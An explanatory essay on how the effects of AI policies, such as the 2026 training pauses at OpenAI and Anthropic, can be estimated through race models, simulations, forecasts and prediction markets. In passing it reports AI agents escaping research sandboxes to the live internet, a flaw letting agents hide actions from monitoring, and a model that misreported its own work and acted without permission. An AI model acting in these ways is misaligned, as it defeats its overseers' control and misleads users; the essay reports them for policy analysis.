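OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't say how many days they had added to any release. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes the company as releasing models "at breakneck speed". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, around the time of the second pause. The pauses may still have had an effect, since Astra might have come out earlier without the first one, and a pause in training may mainly delay models that are months from release.

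A pause in training may delay a release by less than the length of the pause. Suppose a developer stops training for two weeks, and its engineers spend the time on work they would otherwise have done later, such as fixing bugs and preparing experiments. If this recovers half of the lost time, the release is one week late. If the release was waiting for something else, such as a new data centre, the pause may not delay it at all.

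Safeguards that outlast a pause can cause more delay than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. If this computing power were the only limit on a ten-week training run, and the company had no spare chips, monitoring would add two weeks to every such run.

Pausing one company can also delay the frontier, the most capable AI that anyone has, by less than it delays that company. Suppose the leading developer would release a new model on 1 June, and a rival would release an equally capable one on 1 July. The leader stops for three months and releases on 1 September. If the rival doesn't change its pace, the frontier reaches that level on 1 July, only a month late. The delay to the frontier would be the same if the leader stopped for a year.

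| What the rival does | When the rival releases | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its pace | 1 July | 1 month |
| Speeds up to take the lead | Mid-June | Half a month |
| Relaxes because the leader has stopped | Mid-July | 1½ months |
| Stops for three months too | 1 October | 3 months |

In the last row, the leader's release on 1 September sets the frontier. The pause has three times as much effect as in the first row because the rival joins it. To predict which row applies, we would need a model of how rivals respond, such as the race models of Armstrong and colleagues or Fudenberg and Koh.

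### Why did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at handling complex jobs alone, but in tests it sometimes misled users about what it had done or carried on with a task without checking whether it was allowed to. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

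OpenAI's safety policy may well have contributed to the cancellation, but any of several other factors might have been enough without it. The model's faults would make it a worse product, since customers don't want software that misreports its work or uses their other services without asking. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* notes that a Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, and that Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June. OpenAI had also just released three other models, so it had less to lose by holding one back.

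OpenAI describes the decision as separate from its September training pause, so we shouldn't count it among that pause's effects. We don't know how long the delay will be. The company hopes to reuse the underlying model in future versions of GPT-6. If it releases a better-behaved version with the same abilities in December, it will have delayed those abilities by about two months.

The case for crediting the policy would be stronger if OpenAI had written down before the tests what would rule out a release, and had applied the same standard to earlier models when it was under less scrutiny.

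### Compute overhang

Some people argue that a pause could lead to faster progress afterwards. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a blog post by the research group AI Impacts, describes a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can suddenly train much larger models than before. This unused potential is called a compute overhang or hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the phrase in an older sense, as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when the software for them arrives.

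Suppose the largest training run normally uses four times as much computing power each year, and a ban freezes it for two years. When the ban ends, the largest run uses one-sixteenth of the computing power it would have used without the ban. If it then grows fourfold a year again, developers stay two years behind. If it grows eightfold a year, they catch up in four years. If they can obtain 16 times as much computing power immediately, the ban's effect on the size of training runs disappears.

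The argument therefore assumes that developers can scale up suddenly. They would need enough chips, electricity and money, and methods that work at a size nobody could test during the ban. It also assumes that chips keep improving at nearly the same rate when nobody can use them for larger training runs, which is plausible if companies keep buying chips to run existing models. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that the argument requires the ban to end suddenly or be easy to evade. If a limit on training stays in force, it doesn't matter what developers would do without it.

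A comment on *Against “argument from overhang risk”* gives a higher estimate. It supposes that three new generations of Nvidia chips arrive during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, so that a billion dollars buys 64 times as much computing afterwards. But Nvidia has usually taken about two years to replace its gaming chips, the kind in the example. At that rate, one or two new generations would arrive during the pause, and a billion dollars would buy 4 or 16 times as much.

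The original post, *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, says that people who raise overhang risk often don't make clear whether they think a pause would do harm or only help less than it seems to. The two-year ban example supports only the weaker claim, because even if developers catch up immediately, no model arrives earlier than it would have without the ban.

We need a further reason to conclude that the ban does harm. AI Impacts suggests that a sudden jump would give safety researchers less time to work with the most advanced models, and society less time to get used to each level of ability. Others reject the conclusion that developers should therefore keep going. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls racing ahead suicidal because nobody is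 close to knowing how to make very powerful AI safe.

AI Impacts looked for other technologies in which progress had stopped and then caught up quickly, and found no clear example. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* counts land speed records as a partial case, but the fast growth didn't last. The US Navy between the world wars may be another, but the size of a navy depends more on international politics than on technology.

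This is weak evidence against an overhang in AI. As a reader pointed out in a comment on the AI Impacts blog, many technologies are held back by a lack of research on the technology itself, which a pause stops. AI may be held back by computing power, which gets cheaper whether or not developers pause. A good historical test would need a technology that depends on a separate, steadily improving input and whose development stopped for an unrelated reason.

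An overhang matters much less for pauses as short as those of 2026. If training runs grow fourfold a year, they grow by only about 5% in two weeks.

### What developers do with the time

A pause can be worthwhile even if rivals catch up and frontier capabilities arrive no later, because the developer can use the time to make its systems safer. During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used and resumed training on 1 October. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use, so the exercise may also have made other organisations safer.

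The value of this work also depends on what engineers would have done without the pause. Suppose the next training run has a 10% chance of causing a serious break-in, and repairs made during a pause reduce it to 6%. If engineers would have made half of that improvement while training continued, the risk without a pause would have been 8%, so the pause reduced it by two percentage points, not four.

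Anthropic had started improving its security well before it paused. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*, the company moved many employees, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy work starting in early April. If we compared Anthropic's security in June and September, we would wrongly credit the pause with some improvements that those engineers would have made without it.

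A pause can also delay safety research, because much of that research uses the most advanced models. OpenAI stopped many kinds of work until it could move them to more secure systems, and it prioritized moving safety and alignment research. Anthropic supports coordinated limits on the pace of AI development partly because it thinks alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities advance. A pause that stops safety and capabilities work equally doesn't serve that purpose.

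Counting flaws or incidents is a poor way to measure the benefit, because a more thorough search finds more incidents even if agents are behaving better. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports, for example, that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began a broad review in July.

Outside testers could provide better evidence by making the same attacks with the same effort before and after a pause, and again at a company that didn't pause. METR and Redwood Research have already done part of this. In October 2026, they reported weaknesses they had found earlier that year in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it uses, but METR and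 Redwood have not checked the repairs.

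## How can a policy's effect be estimated before it is adopted?

A government considering a compulsory pause has to decide before it can see the result, and there may be no earlier pause similar enough to learn from. Analysts have four main ways to estimate the effect in advance.

| Method | Where the estimate comes from | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Structural model | Equations for what companies want and what limits them | Companies' goals, limits and beliefs |
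| Simulation | Artificial actors that interact inside a computer | How each actor responds |
| Expert forecast | The judgement of people who know the subject | Their judgement, and a shared idea of what the policy is |
| Conditional prediction market | Prices of bets that count only if the government adopts the policy | Traders know what the decision-makers know |

### Solving the model again under a new rule

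Analysts build a structural model, the kind Lucas recommended, by specifying what each company wants, what limits it and what it believes about its rivals. They fit the model's unknown numbers to behaviour under the current rules, then change a rule in the model and work out what the companies would choose.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* applies this method to three developers in a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates programming and AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. More capability research shortens the takeoff, which leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe and raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three developers.

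Each developer tries to maximise

U = S × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)

where S is the chance that no developer causes a catastrophe, T is the number of months until this developer finishes the takeoff, and r is the rate at which it discounts later rewards (0.25% a month). B is what the company will be worth without a catastrophe, Π is an extra prize for commercial leadership, and p is its chance of winning that prize, which rises with its lead. The solution is a Nash equilibrium.

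The numbers come mainly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The paper assumes that developers now spend half their computing power on capability research, and calculates how much a head start must improve their odds of winning the prize for them to do so. It finds that a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

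A developer that delays by one more month loses 0.25% to discounting and about 2.5% to lower odds of winning the prize, or 2.75% in total. Its own delay removes only a third of the hazard that a joint delay would remove, so it will slow down only if a month's delay by all three developers would cut the total hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. If a common rule delays all three together, nobody's odds of winning change, so a cut of 0.25% is enough to justify the month.

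| Rule | Share spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Best common limit that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Best common limit for the developers | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If only one developer keeps to the 0.06% limit, its rivals slow down from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction in risk is about 27% of the reduction when the limit binds every developer.

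The model also shows how developers might partly offset a safety measure. If audits made safety research 25% more productive and developers kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk would fall only to 66%. An analyst who ignored this response would overestimate the benefit by a third.

The model's match with the current research share is no evidence that it is right, because the reward for speed was chosen to produce that match. The same share could result from a large prize that depends weakly on speed or a smaller prize that depends on it strongly. The results are also sensitive to assumptions. If the takeoff lasted less than about 13 months, no reward for speed would make developers choose a 50% share. If the full-speed risk were 25%, the common limit would reduce it to 3.8%, a fall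 of 21 percentage points instead of 69.

Some conclusions depend less on the assumed danger. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single regulated developer and asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers, mostly early in the takeoff, lowers the risk from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the assumed danger is smaller. The same condition determines which source is cheaper in both cases. People who disagree about the danger could therefore use the model to choose between the two sources if they accept its other assumptions.

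A model's predictions also depend on who makes the decisions in it. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of investment in AI, has a single planner choose investment for the whole economy. The planner counts benefits that a real company would lose when others copied its research, so it may invest more than companies would. An optional setting corrects for this by making the planner count only part of the benefit of research, such as half. But a model with one planner has no rival developers, so it can't predict how one developer would respond to a rule on another.

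Even a good estimate can go out of date. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) presents a model in which policies that increase price competition among companies building on AI models help consumers only when computing or data preparation is fairly expensive, while subsidies for computing help only when these costs are fairly low. A government could correctly choose to promote price competition, but if costs fell enough before its law took effect, subsidies would have become the better choice.

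Structural models have passed strict tests in other fields. Before the BART rail system opened in the San Francisco Bay Area, the economist Daniel McFadden and his colleagues studied how commuters chose between cars and buses, and forecast that 6.3% would travel by BART. The official forecast was 15%, and the actual figure was 6.2%. The team's forecast was this close partly because it overestimated how many people would walk to stations and underestimated how many would drive there, and these errors offset each other.

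*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses a formula from McFadden's work for the chance of winning the prize. McFadden had records of hundreds of commuters choosing between real alternatives, but there are only a few frontier developers, and they keep most of their choices secret. A fair test of the racing model would be to forecast how much rivals will slow down the next time a developer announces a long restriction on its research, then compare the forecast with what they do.

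### Artificial companies and artificial people

In an agent-based model, a researcher gives many artificial actors rules of behaviour and lets them interact. The researcher can run the same artificial world with and without a policy and observe both potential outcomes for every actor, which is impossible with real actors (Holland's Fundamental Problem).

These models are useful when people copy one another. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave an example about riots that works equally well for safety testing. Suppose each of 100 companies will stop testing once enough others have stopped. The first will stop even if no others have, the second will stop once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on up to 99. The first company stops, which makes the second stop, and eventually all 100 have stopped. Now suppose a small subsidy persuades the second company to hold out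 until two others have stopped. Then only the first company stops, and the other 99 keep testing.

If another company had also needed just one other company to stop, the subsidy would have achieved nothing, yet the two industries would look almost identical in any survey. An agent-based model can show that a policy might have a very large effect, but predicting whether it will requires details that researchers rarely have. *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a review of these methods, notes that modellers often fail to provide convincing evidence that their mechanisms match those in the real world.

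Researchers can now use language models as the actors in a simulation instead of writing rules for how the actors behave. In *Automated Social Science*, Manning, Zhu and Horton (2024) had copies of GPT-4 act out a negotiation, a bail hearing, a job interview and an auction. They ran each scene many times, varying features such as the buyer's budget and the seller's attachment to the item in the negotiation, and estimated each feature's effect on the outcome. In the auction, the final price was always close to the second-highest amount a bidder was willing to pay, as economic theory predicts.

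They also asked GPT-4 to predict the results without running the simulation. It usually got the direction of an effect right, but its estimates were on average 13.2 times too large. Running the simulation therefore produced information that asking the model directly did not. However, the predictions were compared with the behavior of simulated people, so the study doesn't show that either method can predict what real people do.

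Simulated companies have also done better at some decisions than others. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), language models ran competing firms, deciding how much to produce and how much to invest in cutting costs. Their investments were close to the theoretical optimum, but their production was far from it, and the larger firms produced too little, which pushed up prices. The comparison was again with theory rather than with real firms. A regulator who used these models to forecast the effect of a tax on production might get a poor answer even if their investment decisions looked sensible.

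*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) applied language models to AI policy. It studied political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism caused by AI in the media, using three short stories for each harm, set in the United States about five years ahead. Members of the public had suggested possible measures, such as requiring publishers to disclose their use of AI. The 31 measures against political manipulation could be combined in more than two billion ways.

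One language model rewrote the stories as if a given set of measures were in force, and another scored how severe and how widespread the harm was, each from 1 to 5. A genetic algorithm then searched for good combinations of measures by repeatedly mixing and slightly altering the best sets found so far. It could also factor in the measures' cost, as judged by the researchers, and their popularity with the public.

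| What the search valued | Average number of measures chosen | Average fall in severity |
|---|---|---|
| Only reducing harm | 11 | 1.76 points |
| Reducing harm and low cost | 3 | 1.67 points |
| Reducing harm, low cost and popularity | 1 | 1.28 points |

A single measure reduced severity nearly three-quarters as much as 11 measures did. This may be because a few measures account for most of the reduction, or because a language model that has to rewrite a story under a new policy tends to write one in which the policy succeeds. Researchers could test this by giving the model a plainly useless measure and seeing how much the stories improve.

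To check the model's scores, Barnett and colleagues asked 109 people to rate 18 stories. The model's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for how widespread the harm was and 0.62 for plausibility, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This shows that the model can roughly predict how harmful a story seems to the public. The comparison doesn't test whether the measures would reduce harm, and the researchers describe their results only as perceived harm reduction. They recommend using the method to choose which policies to study further. The simulation doesn't include companies deciding how to respond to a rule.

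The best evidence that language models can predict real effects comes from survey experiments, in which people read different texts and answer the same questions. In 2024, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate Americans' answers in 70 such experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. The correlation was 0.90 for unpublished experiments, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training.

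Many policy decisions depend on the size of the effect, and a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the predicted sizes are right. If every prediction were exactly three times too large, the correlation would still be 1.

There are also good reasons to doubt that this success carries over to frontier developers. A survey experiment averages the answers of hundreds of people, whereas the effect of an AI law may depend on the decisions of five companies. Survey respondents also have little reason to look for loopholes, while a company can spend months with its lawyers and engineers looking for one, as Nvidia did when it designed chips just below the export limits. Public writing contains millions of examples of people's opinions, but few honest accounts of how a company decided to respond to a regulation.

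Researchers could test this by taking a language model trained before a rule appeared, describing the rule and the companies it covers, and recording the model's predictions for each company. The American chip rules since 2022 and the European AI Act would supply dozens of cases. Until someone runs this test, simulated companies are more useful for finding loopholes that officials have overlooked than for estimating how many companies will use them.

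### Asking experts

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports a 2025 pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight experts in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on many subjects. They estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029.

In the question, progress meant growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. The threefold speed-up would mean that effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it had grown tenfold a year for those six years, a millionfold in total, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

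The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Participants then made new forecasts assuming that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%.

It is too early to score these forecasts, since the period runs to the end of 2028. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress became about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, but this is not directly comparable with the forecasts because it concerns one company's benchmark scores, not effective compute, and its baseline is March 2024 to October 2025. If progress in that period was already 1.5 times as fast as between 2018 and 2024, then 1.9 times the later pace is 2.85 times the earlier one, almost threefold. If the estimate were instead on the same scale as the forecasts, progress in the following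 year would have to be 4.1 times as fast as the baseline to bring the two-year average up to three.

METR's account of the pilot includes forecasts that depend on test results, but none that depend on a policy. Assumptions about policy may still have influenced the answers. The study also asked about four extreme events, such as a disaster as serious as COVID-19 or a halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Some superforecasters gave low estimates partly because they expected people to intervene. It would therefore be circular to use the low median as evidence that intervention is unnecessary, since some of the estimates behind it assume intervention.

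A better survey would ask for two forecasts of the same outcome, one assuming the government adopts a specified policy and one assuming it doesn't. Forecasters would also need to know why the government acted, because a pause that follows a serious accident is evidence of a more dangerous world than a pause chosen by a coin toss.

Forecasts of a trial's result are easier to check. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of novices would complete all three laboratory tasks in Hong and colleagues' biology trial, before its results were known.

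| Group | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI, but it is less clear that they were wrong about its effect. Their medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.3, which is within the trial's confidence interval for that ratio (0.24 to 2.62). The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate, but they imply a ratio of 1.3, which is closer to the measured 0.79 than the superforecasters' 2. Estimating how often something happens is a different skill from estimating how much an intervention changes it, and a good record in one may be weak evidence of skill in the other.

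Economists and machine-learning experts expected AI to save programmers almost 40% of their time in METR's first trial, but it slowed them down. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* describes forecasters as mostly right about benchmark scores in 2025 but less reliable about real-world effects, which are usually what governments want to know about.

### Betting on the result

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed using markets to estimate the effects of policies. In the system he calls futarchy, voters or their representatives choose a goal, such as fewer serious AI incidents, and the government adopts a policy if traders expect it to serve that goal.

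One contract might pay $1 if a serious incident happens within a year, with bets refunded unless the government pauses AI training. If the contract trades at 36 cents, traders think there is about a 36% chance of an incident given a pause. A second contract, with bets refunded if the government does pause, gives the chance of an incident without a pause. Traders who know something useful can profit by correcting the prices, so they have a reason to do research and to be honest.

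The objection is that each price estimates what happens when a government pauses, not what a pause causes. The blogger Dynomight explained the problem in *Prediction Market Does Not Imply Causation* (2022). An invented example shows how misleading the prices can be. Suppose that officials see warning signs 30% of the time. The risk of an incident is then 60%, or 45% if they pause training. At calm times, it is 10%, or 5% with a pause. Officials pause after 80% of warnings and at 10% of calm times. In 2,000 such decisions, we would expect:

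| | Pauses | Incidents after a pause | No pause | Incidents without a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | 480 | 216 (45%) | 120 | 72 (60%) |
| Calm | 140 | 7 (5%) | 1,260 | 126 (10%) |
| All | 620 | 223 (36%) | 1,380 | 198 (14%) |

Traders who can't see the warning signs will correctly price the two contracts at 36 and 14 cents. A government that treated the difference as an effect would conclude that pausing adds 22 percentage points to the risk. In fact, pausing reduces the risk in both situations. If we weight the two situations by how often they occur, we get:

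- P(incident | do(pause)) = 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 5% = 17%
- P(incident | do(no pause)) = 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%

Pausing lowers the risk by eight points on average. The warning signs are a confounder that makes the market prices misleading, and more traders or larger bets would make those prices more precise without correcting the bias.

The bias disappears if traders know everything the decision-makers know. If officials published the warning signs before trading ended, the prices after a warning would be 45 and 60 cents, and their difference would be the true effect. But officials can't publish everything, since some warnings come from secret intelligence or companies' confidential tests. Traders also have to guess at unwritten influences on the decision, such as how worried the minister is.

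The proposed fix is to decide some cases at random. The government could announce that a lottery will settle 5% of decisions, with an equal chance of pausing or not, and that all bets will be refunded in the other 95%. A pause chosen by lottery gives no information about warning signs, so the prices would be 17 and 25 cents. In 2011, the computer scientist Yiling Chen and colleagues proved that a market used to make decisions reliably rewards honest trading only if every option has some chance of being chosen.

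Randomisation weakens the market, however. A bet on what happens after a pause would stand in only 2.5% of cases. A trader who expected to make $10,000 if the bet stood would expect only $250 on average, which wouldn't pay for much research. The organisers could attract traders by allowing much larger bets or subsidising the market, but either would tie up a lot of money in bets that usually end in refunds.

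The lottery also forces some bad decisions. If the government would otherwise pause after every warning, the lottery would prevent about 25 pauses in every 1,000 warnings. Each of those pauses would have lowered the risk of an incident by 15 percentage points, so we would expect about four extra incidents. The lottery would also order about 25 pauses in every 1,000 calm periods, whatever the drawbacks.

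Traders must also believe that the government will obey the lottery. If they expect ministers to overrule it whenever the warning signs are serious, the warning signs will influence which pauses happen, and the bias will return. A promise to obey the lottery is easier to believe for smaller decisions, such as which of several similar models to inspect first. A government could use lotteries for these decisions without giving up much, but the prices would reflect the expected effects of inspections, not of a national pause.

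## How much causal evidence should a government wait for?

Models, simulations, forecasts and markets can all leave a government unsure whether a policy will work. Acting early on an uncertain estimate can entrench a rule that doesn't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". The best AI systems improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and bring into force.

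A government needs evidence about the size of a danger and about how much a particular policy would reduce it. Bengio and colleagues find that both kinds are scarce. Tests before release often fail to predict how a model behaves in use, and there is little evidence on whether developers' safety practices reduce risk in the real world. Public argument has mostly been about the danger, but proof of a danger doesn't show a government which rules would reduce it.

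### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before committing heavily to a policy. They also want policy to produce evidence, for example through pre-release tests and incident reports. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, used similar reasoning that year when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models.

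Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing, because developers decide what to publish. When Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its causes. Existing evidence is also a poor guide to rare failures. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. A shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight would complete nine flights safely about 39% of the time.

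Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation. These cases show that companies can abuse the demand for evidence, but they are a biased sample because both dangers turned out to be real. In 1976, by contrast, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an expected swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine gave about one recipient in 100,000 a rare paralysing illness. Tobacco also differs from AI because there was strong evidence by the mid-1960s that smoking caused lung cancer, although the industry disputed it, and nobody has comparable evidence about an AI catastrophe.

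Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, for example by restricting the release of certain kinds of model. Process regulation limits how they do it, for example by making them register models, report incidents or commission outside risk assessments. Casper and colleagues accept that uncertainty can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but see it as a reason to adopt process regulation now. They list 15 goals for process regulation. By their count, the European Union had at least partly met 14 by February 2025, and the US government only one.

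The downside of process rules, such as model registration, isn't always negligible. New York City's law on hiring algorithms, for example, produced few audits because employers could decide that it didn't apply to them. More documents also don't necessarily make officials better informed. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments to US regulators, describes a danger called information capture, in which companies gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of the information they supply. A government that demands safety reports therefore also needs staff who can check them.

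### Risks with no track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether anyone can estimate the largest risks. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from thousands of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid impact, which nobody has seen, from the frequency of small ones and the laws of physics. For human extinction caused by AI, there are no similar past cases and no reliable theory, so the estimates rest on personal judgement.

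These judgements vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less.

A forecaster's good record on other questions can't settle who is right about AI risk. Suppose a forecaster never gives an event less than a 1% chance, even when the true chance is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that distinguishing her from a perfect forecaster by their scores would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. They conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI development based on such estimates, and that people who want to limit others' freedom must justify their estimates. They prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

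That is a strong argument against putting 3% into a cost-benefit calculation as if someone had measured it. But the essay also claims that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. As one reader objects in a comment, the same uncertainty applies to that claim. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that a restriction would raise it.

Some decisions don't need a precise estimate. Suppose a policy would halve the risk of a disaster that would cost 1,000 times as much as the policy. The policy is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.2%, so the median expert and the median superforecaster should both support it. If the policy cost ten times as much, the threshold would be 2%, and they would disagree. This calculation still assumes that the policy would halve the risk, a causal estimate the tournament didn't provide, and that the disaster has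 a finite cost. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if people treat extinction as almost infinitely bad, even a tiny probability can justify any policy.

Despite their argument, Bommasani's group and Casper's both want rules that produce information. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, also recommends that governments set up "evidence-generating reporting" by frontier developers. The disagreement about expensive restrictions is harder to resolve.

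### Choosing when the evidence gives only a range

The economist Charles Manski has argued since the 1990s that researchers should report the whole range of effects that their data allow, instead of adding doubtful assumptions to get a single number. He and Daniel Nagin studied young offenders in Utah, 11% of whom went to residential treatment. Within two years, 77% of the residential group and 59% of the others had reoffended. Judges may have sent the most difficult cases to residential treatment, so the treatment may not have caused the 18-point gap.

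Without further assumptions, we don't know how the 89% would have behaved in residential treatment. If none of them had reoffended, the overall rate with residential treatment for everyone would have been 0.11 × 77%, or about 8%. If all of them had, it would have been 97%. By the same reasoning, the rate with no residential treatment would have been between 53% and 64%. The effect of residential treatment is therefore between −55 and +45 percentage points. Assumptions about how judges choose can narrow that range, but people who reject the assumptions have no reason to accept the narrower range.

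A government that knows only a range for a policy's effect can still compare ways of choosing. Suppose 1,000 companies sell AI software to hospitals, and failures of that software cost $100 million a year. Compulsory inspections would cost $30 million a year and would prevent either all of the failures or none. Officials think there is a 20% chance that they would prevent them all. An option's regret is how much more it costs than the option officials would have chosen if they had known the truth.

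| Option | Cost if inspections prevent nothing | Cost if they prevent every failure | Expected cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspections | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Inspect every company | 130 | 30 | 110 | 30 |
| Inspect a random 70% | 121 | 51 | 107 | 21 |

(All costs are in millions of dollars a year.)

Officials who want the lowest expected cost will choose no inspections. Those who want to limit their largest regret will prefer inspecting every company to inspecting none, because wasting $30 million on useless inspections is a smaller mistake than losing $70 million by going without effective ones. Inspecting 70% of the companies, a strategy Manski calls diversification, would limit their regret to $21 million whether or not inspections work.

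Both rules have weaknesses. The lowest expected cost depends on the 20% estimate, which officials may be unable to defend. Least maximum regret ignores probability, so officials using it would choose inspections over none even if the chance that they work were one in a thousand. It is also sensitive to the most extreme outcomes people include. Adding an enormous disaster that a regulation might prevent makes the regulation look attractive, but that advantage disappears if people also add an equally large disaster that it might cause, perhaps by helping a careless rival win a race.

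### The cost of waiting

A government can change its mind, although the table treats the choice as permanent. Over ten years, having no inspections costs $1,000 million, and inspecting every company has an expected cost of $1,100 million. If officials instead inspect a random 70% of companies for one year and learn whether inspections work by comparing them with the other 30%, that year has an expected cost of $107 million. Afterwards, they inspect everyone if inspections work and nobody if they don't, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 100, or $86 million a year. The expected ten-year total is about $881 million. A policy can therefore be worth testing even if adopting it permanently without a test would have a higher expected cost than doing nothing.

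Waiting would be slightly better if another country's study provided the same answer within a year, since the total would then be $874 million. If no such study is coming, waiting produces no information and the total stays at $1,000 million.

The benefit of experimenting depends on the government's willingness to drop a policy that fails. If useless inspections still had a 50% chance of becoming permanent for every company, the total would rise to $989 million, and most of the advantage would disappear. The calculation also assumes that one year is long enough and that a mistake lasting a year does no lasting damage. Neither assumption is safe for a rule against very rare disasters, because officials can learn almost nothing from a year without one.

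### Designing a law that people can evaluate

A government can make a law's effect easier to see by collecting baseline data before the law starts. Suppose serious incidents fall from 20 to 16 in the year after a reporting law begins, but companies now report three-quarters of them instead of one-quarter. Reported incidents will rise from 5 to 12 even though fewer occurred. To avoid this misleading rise, the government could ask companies to record incidents under the new definitions for a year before the law's other duties begin.

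Staggered starts can provide a comparison group, as the random order of the Indian payment card rollout did. A government could draw lots to decide which companies must comply this year and which next year. Every company would eventually have the same duties, which would make the lottery easier to accept. The method fails if the waiting companies prepare early, or if they compete with those already complying.

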